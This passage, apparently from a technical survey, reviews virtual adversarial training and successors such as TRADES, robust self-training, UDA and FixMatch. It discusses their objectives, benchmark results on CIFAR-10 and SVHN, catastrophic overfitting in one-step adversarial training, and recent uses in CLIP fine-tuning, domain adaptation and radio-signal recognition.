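Miyato and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with VAT and one without. They generated virtual adversarial examples from each network and tested both networks on both sets at a range of perturbation sizes. When the images were still recognisable, the VAT network made far fewer mistakes, even on the examples generated from itself. When the perturbations were too large for that, the VAT network changed its answer more often than the other network, which Miyato and colleagues considered more natural.

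The test shows that VAT reduces the kind of sensitivity it trains against. It is weak evidence about a determined attacker, because every perturbation came from VAT's own search with one power iteration. The sign of the direction that search finds is random, so some perturbations probably moved the image away from the boundary. An attacker could use the label, try both signs and correct the direction over several steps.

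Examples generated from a different network are usually an even milder test. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks with 20 gradient steps. The network classified 87.60% of the images correctly when the attack used an ordinary network's gradients, but only 49.14% when the attack used the target network's own gradients.

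### TRADES: a similar penalty with a longer search

They had trained that network with TRADES, a defence whose penalty is almost the same as VAT's. A classifier can fail under attack because it misclassifies the clean image, or because it classifies the image correctly but the boundary is within the attacker's reach. Zhang, Xing and colleagues therefore write

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

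Reducing a classifier's ordinary error can increase its robust error, which is its error when an attacker can shift each input by up to ε, and vice versa. In one example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has no ordinary error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can always change its answer and its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but no perturbation changes its answer, so its robust error is only 50%.

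TRADES minimises

labelled loss + α × mean of max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)),

where the maximum is over all r whose entries lie between −ε and ε. Standard adversarial training computes the labelled loss on perturbed images. TRADES keeps that loss on the clean images and relies on the second term for robustness. Apart from the limit on r, this is VAT's objective with a label for every image. TRADES also lets derivatives pass through the clean output, which VAT treats as a constant.

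For two classes, Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove that a penalty of this type limits the boundary error. Let s and s′ be the classifier's scores at x and x + r, with the sign of the score deciding the class. One suitable penalty is the maximum of

log₂(1 + exp(−c s s′)),

where c is a positive constant. If a permitted perturbation changes the class, s and s′ have opposite signs and the penalty is at least 1. The average penalty is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. This guarantee requires the true maximum over r, however, and training only approximates it.

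On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031, the search works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the image, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the image itself.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and change every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Cut each change back to between −ε and ε, and repeat from step 2 until ten steps are complete.

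For small perturbations, gradient ascent behaves like power iteration. But TRADES computes each new gradient where the previous step ended, so it can respond to changes in the network's behaviour further from the image. Running VAT with K = 10 would compute all ten gradients at distance ξ from the image, which would give a more accurate eigenvector of H but no information about the network's behaviour at distance ε.

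The table compares networks on CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy after a 20-step attack with the same ε.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | 95.34 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on output changes under random noise | 94.64 | 0.15 |
| PGD | 87.30 | 47.04 |
| TRADES, α = 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 |
| TRADES, α = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 |

The method in the second row is the most relevant to VAT. It also penalises changes in the network's output, but it chooses perturbations at random, and it gave almost no protection. A smoothness penalty therefore isn't enough by itself. The choice of perturbation matters far more against deliberate attacks than in the comparisons of VAT with RPT on ordinary test images.

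TRADES increases robustness but reduces clean accuracy. With a smaller network, a ResNet-18, raising α from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.53% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, a much easier task, the same change reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

With ten search steps, TRADES takes 12 passes per update, including one for the penalty and one for the labelled loss. VAT takes three on the same batch. If both skip the weight gradients during the search, an update takes as much computation as 26 forward runs for TRADES and 8 for VAT, a ratio of a little over three.

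### Robustness from unlabelled images

The TRADES penalty needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled images. Two groups studied this in 2019, partly because earlier theory suggested that robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification.

Both groups analysed a simple model with two classes, whose inputs form Gaussian clouds around opposite points, μ and −μ. The classifier takes the sign of w·x, where w is the average of the training inputs after multiplying each by its label, 1 or −1. Small random errors in the entries of w mostly cancel on an ordinary input. But an attacker who can change every entry of x by ε can shift w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w, so the errors no longer cancel.

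More data reduces these errors, and most of it can be unlabelled. A rough classifier trained on a few labels predicts the labels of the remaining inputs, and averaging over them gives a much more accurate w even though some predictions are wrong. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, prove that one labelled example can be enough in this model, provided there are at least a constant times ε²√I unlabelled examples.

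They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, and on SVHN, with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images. They compared three ways of using the unlabelled images. The first applies VAT's penalty but finds the perturbation with ten steps of PGD. The second assigns each image a fixed pseudo-label from an ordinary classifier and then uses standard adversarial training. The third, UAT++, combines the two.

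Under a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10, UAT++ had 54.1% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for training on the labelled images alone and 55.5% for training on all the images with their true labels. On SVHN, the figures were 84.4%, 66.0% and 86.2%. On both datasets, unlabelled images therefore improved robustness almost as much as labelled ones.

The study also includes a direct comparison with VAT. Because the attacks limited each pixel separately, Uesato and colleagues replaced VAT's power iteration with a single sign step of size ε. Using ten steps instead raised robust accuracy by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on SVHN. The single-step version still beat the methods without unlabelled data by about 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.3 points on SVHN.

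The difference between the datasets may partly reflect the size of the attack, ε, which was 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 but 0.01, about a third as large, on SVHN. A single step should work better when ε is small. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of attack size.

They found that PGD worked better when it attacked the network's most likely class than when it directly increased the KL divergence. If the random starting point makes the network more confident, increasing the divergence can raise that confidence further instead of moving the image towards the decision boundary. VAT has the same problem with the sign of its perturbation.

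They also found that either the clean output or the pseudo-label had to be held constant on unlabelled images. Otherwise, the network learned to give every class the same probability on those images, and its test accuracy was close to chance. This is an extreme version of the trivial solution that labelled examples normally prevent, and it supports holding the clean output constant, as VAT does.

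Wrong pseudo-labels did surprisingly little harm. Even when the classifier that supplied them was wrong on 48% of images, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with purely supervised training. Uesato and colleagues suggest that unlabelled images mainly help make the network smooth, which doesn't require knowing their classes.

Their larger experiments show how much a robustness result can depend on the attack. They trained on all of CIFAR-10 plus 200,000 unlabelled images from a web collection. With the same type of network as TRADES, UAT++ was 5.07 points better under the 20-step attack but only 0.77 points better under MultiTargeted, which tries every wrong class separately, with 200 steps from each of 20 random starts. With a deeper network, the advantage under MultiTargeted rose to 3.72 points (56.30% against 52.58%), but much of this gain came from the larger network.

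Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used 500,000 images from the same collection in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their method, robust self-training, first uses an ordinary classifier with 96% accuracy to assign pseudo-labels, then trains a second network on all the images with the TRADES loss. They also tried an alternative closer to VAT, which applies the divergence penalty to the unlabelled images without pseudo-labels. The last column of the table shows accuracy after a PGD attack that they tuned against their own network.

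| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4 | 0 |
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Divergence penalty on unlabelled images | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training | 89.7 | 62.5 |

The VAT-like version used the same ten-step search as robust self-training, so VAT's single step doesn't explain its poor result. The difference comes from the pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues suggest that accurate, fixed pseudo-labels give the network a direct signal. A network in robust training has lower clean accuracy, so its own changing predictions are a worse guide. Uesato and colleagues also found that pseudo-labels worked better than the divergence penalty on CIFAR-10, though the two were about equal on SVHN.

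Entropy minimisation improved VAT's accuracy on ordinary test images but harmed robust training. With a smaller network, adding it at a weight of 0.6 reduced accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 43.4% and clean accuracy from 81.5% to 60.0%. At a weight of 3, accuracy fell to 15.4% under attack and 19.1% on clean images.

Carmon and colleagues also replaced the search with strong random noise, then had the trained network classify many noisy copies of each image and take a majority vote. This method, called randomised smoothing, gives a statistical guarantee for the vote. With robust self-training, the guarantee covered 63.8% of CIFAR-10 test images for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, a quarter of the usual limit of 8/255. The noise had a typical length of about 14, while the guarantee covered perturbations of length 0.435.

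The running times show how much computation a ten-step search adds. Robust self-training with the search took 28 hours on four graphics cards for 39,000 updates. With random noise instead, it took 40 hours on two cards for 156,000 updates. Each update with the search therefore took about 5.6 times as much card time, close to the sixfold difference expected from 12 passes per update instead of two.

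### Why training with one step can fail

The eigenvector argument applies only very close to x. The direction that changes the output fastest there may not be the most damaging one at the distances an attack can reach.

Suppose the divergence grows as 2t² along one direction, where t is the distance from x, but levels off at 0.1. Along another direction it grows as 0.5t² and doesn't level off. The eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so power iteration chooses the first direction. At t = 1, however, the divergence is 0.1 in that direction and 0.5 in the other. More power iterations only bring the result closer to the direction with the weaker perturbation. A search that computes new gradients further out can find the stronger one, because the divergence stops rising in the first direction but keeps rising in the second.

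Training can make this mismatch worse. A network can reduce a one-step penalty either by becoming smooth or by bending its output so that the gradient near x no longer leads to damaging perturbations. In labelled adversarial training, this can happen suddenly. Wong and Rice called it "catastrophic overfitting" when accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on the training images.

In one experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came at about epoch 13. Accuracy under the one-step attack rose sharply while accuracy under a ten-step attack fell. Testing only with the one-step attack would have shown an apparent improvement, because the network had overfitted to that attack rather than to the training images. The paper also reports the collapse with a different one-step attack, so the sign step isn't the only cause.

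*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that on CIFAR-10, one-step training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, while ten-step training reached 50.48%. Starting the single step from a random point helps at the usual attack size, but at 16/255 it gave 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten steps. The paper argues that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, so the linear approximation is more accurate.

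These experiments used labelled attacks, so they don't prove that VAT collapses in the same way. But VAT shares the main weakness, because it uses the model's behaviour near x to choose a direction and then moves the full distance ε along it. Its random start doesn't shorten the perturbation, because the algorithm always rescales the perturbation to length ε. Such a collapse could also go unnoticed in VAT's usual experiments, which measure accuracy on clean images.

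Several remedies keep most of the speed of one-step training. Wong and Rice test a small batch with PGD during training and stop when robust accuracy falls. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switches to PGD for a few batches after a collapse, which allowed a network trained without random starts to recover repeatedly. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues add stronger noise before the step and don't cut the result back to the usual limit. This prevented collapse at larger attack sizes in their tests, which is hard to explain by shorter perturbations alone. But *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that the *Make Some Noise* method also collapses when the attack size is large enough.

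A stronger search is the more reliable solution. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that one-step training collapsed after 19 epochs on CIFAR-10 and that multi-step examples could prevent this. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) points out that the added computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. Even a longer search can't guarantee robustness, so researchers still need to test the trained network with a stronger attack, usually AutoAttack.

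One-step training can still produce useful robustness, as SCP's results under a fairly mild version of AutoAttack suggest.

### Divergence penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still penalises the divergence between clean and perturbed outputs, but often as one part of a larger objective. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty to fine-tune CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match images with captions. Earlier defences usually fine-tuned CLIP to classify perturbed images from a labelled dataset such as ImageNet, which made it less accurate on other kinds of images. Xing and colleagues instead use a million captioned web images, to stay closer to CLIP's original training.

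For each batch, their method looks for perturbations that make the images match their captions as poorly as possible. It then trains the image encoder to restore the correct matches. An optional penalty adds

KL(p(x + r) ‖ p(x)) + KL(p(x + r) ‖ p₀(x + r)),

where p lists the probabilities that an image belongs with each caption in the batch, and p₀ is the corresponding output of the original CLIP. The first term is VAT's divergence with the two outputs in reverse order, and with captions in place of classes. The second keeps the new model close to the old one. A further penalty limits changes in the image features.

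Xing and colleagues report better overall results than earlier fine-tuning methods on 14 datasets. The divergence penalty mainly improved robustness, while the feature penalty helped preserve clean accuracy. Unlike VAT, the method needs the correct caption to find each perturbation, so it can't use images without text. This is less limiting than it would be for an ordinary classifier, because web captions are much easier to collect than class labels.

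Catastrophic overfitting also affects current methods for models that combine text, sound and images. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, found that such models can be much more sensitive to one type of input than another. Giving the most sensitive type a larger share of the perturbation made attacks stronger, but they did not do this in training because it could interfere with existing protections against collapse. Instead, they used one-step training with a penalty on the gradient for each type of input. Like VAT, this method penalises sensitivity, but it uses labels and does not compare two outputs.

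*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) also uses a KL divergence, but its aim is to reduce the probability that a random perturbation causes a mistake. The divergence compares two distributions over possible inputs, one concentrated near the original image and the other on inputs that the network gets wrong. The training gives less weight to the most damaging examples. For instance, with a scaling constant of 1, two perturbed images with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. This makes sense for random disturbances, but an attacker would look for the rare cases that receive little weight.

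For language models, smoothness around word embeddings protects even less directly against attacks. SMART's penalty covers only tiny changes to each embedding, while an attacker who replaces a word changes its embedding far more. The network can therefore be very smooth within SMART's limit and still change its answer when someone substitutes a synonym. VAT-D trains on word replacements, which are closer to what an attacker can do, but it was only slightly more accurate than SMART on the deliberately misleading sentences of ANLI.

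## Data augmentation as a rival, and present uses of the method

In 2017, Miyato and colleagues compared VAT mostly with other groups' published error rates, so differences in networks and tuning could explain part of any gap. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues rebuilt the main methods in one code base. Each method used the same 28-layer residual network and had 1,000 trials of automatic tuning, as did a baseline trained only on the labelled images. The table gives test errors in per cent. Mean Teacher, a relative of the Π model, takes its targets from a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of earlier weights.

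| Training | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78 | 7.62 |
| Π model | 16.37 | 7.19 |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87 | 5.65 |
| VAT | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| VAT and entropy minimisation | 13.13 | 5.35 |

VAT was the best single method on CIFAR-10 by two percentage points, and level with Mean Teacher on SVHN. It made 32% fewer errors than the supervised network on CIFAR-10 and 56% fewer on SVHN. Adding entropy minimisation cut VAT's errors by only about 5% on each dataset, whereas in 2017 it had cut them by about a quarter on SVHN.

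Oliver and colleagues also tried entropy minimisation without VAT on two-dimensional data with two crescent-shaped clusters. After 1,000 steps, the network was extremely confident everywhere, but its boundary cut through both clusters, whereas VAT found the right boundary.

Two other results qualify VAT's lead. A network trained first to classify small ImageNet photographs and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images had an error of 12.09%, lower than any semi-supervised method in the table. The error rose only to 12.91% when the researchers removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10's. The same approach gave no convincing results on SVHN, whose house numbers look little like ImageNet photographs. A larger, heavily regularised network had an error of 13.4% on CIFAR-10 without using any unlabelled images.

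VAT also needed a different ε for each dataset, 6 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for SVHN, and tuning it reliably takes many labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled validation images. Oliver and colleagues could not reliably tell the methods apart when the validation set was a tenth the size of the labelled training set.

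### Unlabelled images from other classes

Researchers make the unlabelled images in these benchmarks by hiding labels, so they come from the same classes as the labelled ones. Unlabelled images collected elsewhere may belong to other classes. To simulate this, Oliver and colleagues trained networks to distinguish CIFAR-10's six animal classes with 400 labels per class. They drew the unlabelled images from four classes and varied how many of the four were animals.

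All the methods, including VAT, did worse as the mismatch grew, and adding mismatched unlabelled images could give worse results than adding none. The researchers did not retune the methods for this test, which may have exaggerated the harm.

In *RealMix*, Nair, Fuentes Alonso and Beltramelli (2019) repeated the experiment with other methods. Training on the labelled animals alone gave an error of 20.32%. Mean Teacher's error rose from 17.85% when all the unlabelled images showed animals to 20.57% when none did. Over the same range, the error of MixMatch, which trains on blends of images, rose from 16.75% to 22.08%. The error of their own method, RealMix, rose only from 16.41% to 17.62%. RealMix ignores a fixed share of the unlabelled images, the ones the network is least confident about.

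VAT's penalty should do limited damage here by itself, since it only encourages similar outputs around each truck or ship image. Entropy minimisation is riskier because it pushes the network to classify every truck as some kind of animal. But borrowing RealMix's filter would discard many of the images from which the network learns most under VAT, because VAT's penalty is largest where the network is uncertain.

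### Replacing the search with strong augmentation

VAT's lead among semi-supervised methods was short. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, kept the idea of matching two outputs but replaced the small perturbation with large, recognisable changes to the image. Their method, UDA, treats each unlabelled image as follows:

1. Crop and flip the image slightly, run the network on it and hold the output constant as the target.
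2. Skip the image if its highest class probability is below a threshold, which is 0.8 on CIFAR-10. Otherwise sharpen the target, making it more confident.
3. Make a second version of the image with strong random changes.
4. Train the network to give the target output for this second version.

The strong changes come from RandAugment, which picks at random from 15 operations, such as rotating, shearing, changing the colours or blanking out a patch. The loss in step 4 is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. With a fixed target, cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so it has the same gradient as VAT's penalty would at the same two inputs.

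The next table compares test errors on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the same type of network that Oliver and colleagues used.

| Labelled images | VAT | UDA |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36.03 | 5.43 |
| 500 | 26.11 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 | 18.68 | 4.75 |
| 2,000 | 14.40 | 4.73 |
| 4,000 | 11.05 | 4.32 |

With 250 labels, UDA made about a seventh as many mistakes as VAT. On SVHN with 250 labels, UDA's error was 2.72% and VAT's was 8.41%. The VAT figures come from the developers of MixMatch, so the two methods shared a network design but not a code base. The difference in code matters somewhat, since VAT's error with 4,000 labels is almost three points lower here than in the 2018 comparison, but it can't account for a gap of 30 points. VAT also had enough training, since Nair and colleagues put these runs at about a million updates.

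UDA also differs from VAT in its threshold and sharpened targets, but an ablation suggests that these contribute little by themselves. With 4,000 labels and only cropping and flipping instead of strong augmentation, UDA's error was 10.94%, almost the same as VAT's. Blanking out patches reduced the error to 5.43%, and the full set of augmentations reduced it to 4.32%. A network trained on all 50,000 labels with the full set reached 4.23%, so the other 46,000 labels lowered the error by only 0.09 percentage points.

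UDA does need plenty of unlabelled images. With 250 labels, cutting their number from 50,000 to 10,000 raised the error from 5.43% to 23.17%.

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) simplified the method. If the network's highest probability for the lightly changed image is at least 0.95, FixMatch takes that class as a pseudo-label and trains the network to predict it for the strongly changed version. An output of 0.97 for "cat" becomes the label "cat", while an image whose highest probability is 0.90 contributes nothing to that update. Few images pass the threshold early in training and more do later, so the method needs no schedule to start with easy images.

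FixMatch had an error of 5.07% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 4.26% with 4,000. With four labels per class, its error was 13.81%, about the same as VAT's in 2018 with a hundred times as many labels. The FixMatch paper does not include VAT in its comparison. Such figures depend a lot on training details. Sohn and colleagues' own version of UDA had an error of 8.82% with 250 labels, while Xie and colleagues report 5.43%.

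UDA and FixMatch take less computation per update than VAT. For each unlabelled image, they use the equivalent of four forward runs, one for the target and three for training, while VAT uses six. Each FixMatch update uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images, which takes 512 forward-and-backward passes, not counting the forward runs for the targets. VAT would take 960 on the same batches.

FixMatch takes less computation per step than VAT, but its published accuracy came from very long training. It trained for 1,048,576 updates, or about 540 million passes, while the 2017 VAT networks for CIFAR-10 took about 58 million.

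For text, Xie and colleagues paraphrased each passage by translating it from English to French and back. A network that started from random weights and had 20 labelled film reviews from IMDB misclassified 43.27% of test reviews without UDA and 25.23% with it. When the network started from BERT and was trained further on the unlabelled reviews, UDA reduced the error from 6.50% to 4.20%. VAT had reached 5.91% on the same reviews with 25,000 labels, but with an older kind of network, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Back-translation also requires translation models trained on large collections of translated sentences.

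### Why a small ball covers so little

VAT searches every direction around an image, but only to a short distance, and many harmless changes are much larger. Oliver and colleagues scaled SVHN's pixel values to between −1 and 1 and used ε = 1. If a vertical black-and-white edge ten pixels high in a digit moves sideways by one pixel, ten pixels change by 2 in each of three colour channels, which is a perturbation of length √120, or about 11. A person would hardly notice the change, but it is about 11 times as long as the perturbations VAT allowed.

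Raising ε to 11 would not solve the problem, because the ball would then also contain changes that ruin the image. Shifting the training images at random doesn't solve it either, because VAT compares each shifted image with a perturbed copy of itself, never with the unshifted original.

Xie and colleagues add that VAT's perturbations often contain fine-grained patterns absent from real photographs. They also give a simple model of why variety matters. Link two images if an augmentation can turn one into the other. Matching outputs along the links passes a label on, so one labelled image determines the class of every image in its connected group. If group i contains a share Pᵢ of all images, the probability that a new image belongs to a group without any of the m labelled images is

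Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ.

If 40 labeled images are drawn at random from ten groups of equal size, a given group has a 1.5% chance of containing none of them. With 100 groups, the chance is 67%. Strong augmentation leaves few groups because it links many images, while a small perturbation ball leaves many because it links an image only to near copies of itself.

The model assumes that augmented images remain realistic and keep their class. Sohn and colleagues doubt the first assumption. They think heavily distorted images are almost certainly unlike any in the dataset, and they cite evidence that this helps. The second assumption matters more. RandAugment works because people already knew which changes leave the object in a photograph recognisable, and this knowledge doesn't carry over to every kind of data. There are exceptions even among images. For example, Sohn and colleagues left out horizontal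 flips for the house numbers in SVHN.

### Moving the worst-case search

A worst-case search doesn't have to run over pixels. Suppose a generative model has a decoder G that turns a short code z into an image x = G(z). Changing the code by a small η moves the image by about Bη, where B is the Jacobian of the decoder, and the divergence becomes approximately

½ ηᵀBᵀHBη.

This has the same form as before, with BᵀHB in place of H, so power iteration and finite differences still work. The program only has to backpropagate through the decoder as well as the classifier.

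The restriction can change which direction is worst. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, its H has diagonal entries 9 and 1, and real data vary only along the second input. VAT perturbs the first input, because its entry in H is larger, and so penalises sensitivity to a change that does not occur in real data. A search through the decoder can perturb only the second input, where reducing the classifier's sensitivity would help on real data.

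Yu and colleagues search along these directions for the first of their two penalties and perpendicular to them for the second. The result depends on the generative model, because the search can't find variations that the decoder never learned.

The code can also be a list of transformation settings, such as an angle, a zoom factor and a shift. Then B has one column for each setting, and the search is for the worst small transformation. Searching helps less here than it does on raw inputs. In the quadratic approximation, a random direction among six settings gives on average at least one sixth of the worst-case divergence, while for an image with 3,072 input values the average can be as low as 1/3,072. This may be why UDA and FixMatch do well with meaningful transformations chosen at random.

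Searching for the worst perturbation can still help when labels are scarce, as Park and colleagues found with word replacements. Sohn and colleagues suggest replacing FixMatch's strong augmentation with adversarial perturbations, an option that doesn't depend on the type of data.

### Domain adaptation and radio signals in 2026

Domain adaptation trains a classifier on labelled data from one source so that it works on unlabelled data from another, such as a different person or sensor. The 2018 DIRT-T paper introduced VAT to this field, where it is now used as one of several terms in the training loss.

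In *CPDA* (August 2026), Ott and Mutschler use VAT this way for sensor recordings. Their method makes the network's internal features for each class similar across the two sources. Since the second source has no labels, the method relies on the network's own class probabilities, which the VAT penalty is meant to keep stable. The penalty has a weight of 0.1, against 1 for the labelled loss. They credit VAT to the DIRT-T paper, although VAT is three years older.

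They compared CPDA with 30 other methods, including DIRT-T. The table gives percentage accuracy in recognising activities from phones and watches (HHAR) and sleep stages from brain recordings (EEG). The third network, TCN, is a convolutional network for sequences.

| Network | HHAR, DIRT-T | HHAR, CPDA | EEG, DIRT-T | EEG, CPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 80.11 | 81.82 | 73.48 | 74.39 |
| ResNet18 | 67.89 | 67.79 | 52.37 | 53.27 |
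| TCN | 76.78 | 77.88 | 47.85 | 46.76 |

CPDA was ahead in four of the six comparisons, never by more than two points. DIRT-T came second among all the methods in three of them, a good result for an eight-year-old method. On a third dataset, uWave, DIRT-T's accuracy and F1 score exactly match those of other methods for two of the networks. This looks like a copying error, so those results are best ignored.

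The comparison can't isolate the effect of VAT, because both methods use it. Ott and Mutschler's search over CPDA's settings can't isolate it either, because they tried VAT weights from 0.01 to 0.25 but never zero. They did try switching off the term that rewards confident predictions. The 2018 DIRT-T experiments remain the clearer evidence that VAT helps in domain adaptation.

*Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* comes closer to an ablation. The task is to identify how a transmitter encoded a radio signal. The network first trains without labels, learning to match two altered versions of the same signal. One version has standard changes such as rotation, a time shift or added noise, and the other has a VAT perturbation. A separate consistency penalty keeps the perturbed signal's features close to the original's.

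The network then learns from 220 labelled signals, one for each of 11 encodings at each of 20 noise levels. The table shows how its accuracy changed with different parts of the method.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete method, one power iteration | 43.84 |
| Two power iterations | 41.71 |
| Five power iterations | 40.82 |
| No consistency penalty | 38.38 |
| No perturbation and no consistency penalty | 34.94 |

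The paper attributes the whole drop of 8.90 points in the last row to the missing perturbation. But that row apparently removes the consistency penalty too, and removing only the penalty lowers the result by 5.46 points. The missing perturbation would then account for about 3.4 points.

Even that figure is uncertain. As the weight of the consistency penalty increased from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.7, accuracy rose from 41.78% to 43.84% and then fell to 41.04%, which suggests that differences of two or three points may be partly chance. The lower accuracy with extra power iterations may also be partly chance, though the paper attributes it to perturbations that push signals across class boundaries. The clearer finding is that the extra iterations brought no benefit, while five took 38% longer than one.

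The experiments also don't include a random perturbation of the same length for comparison. With 256 input values, VAT's search should do better than random noise, but some of the 3.4 points could still come from perturbing the input in any direction.
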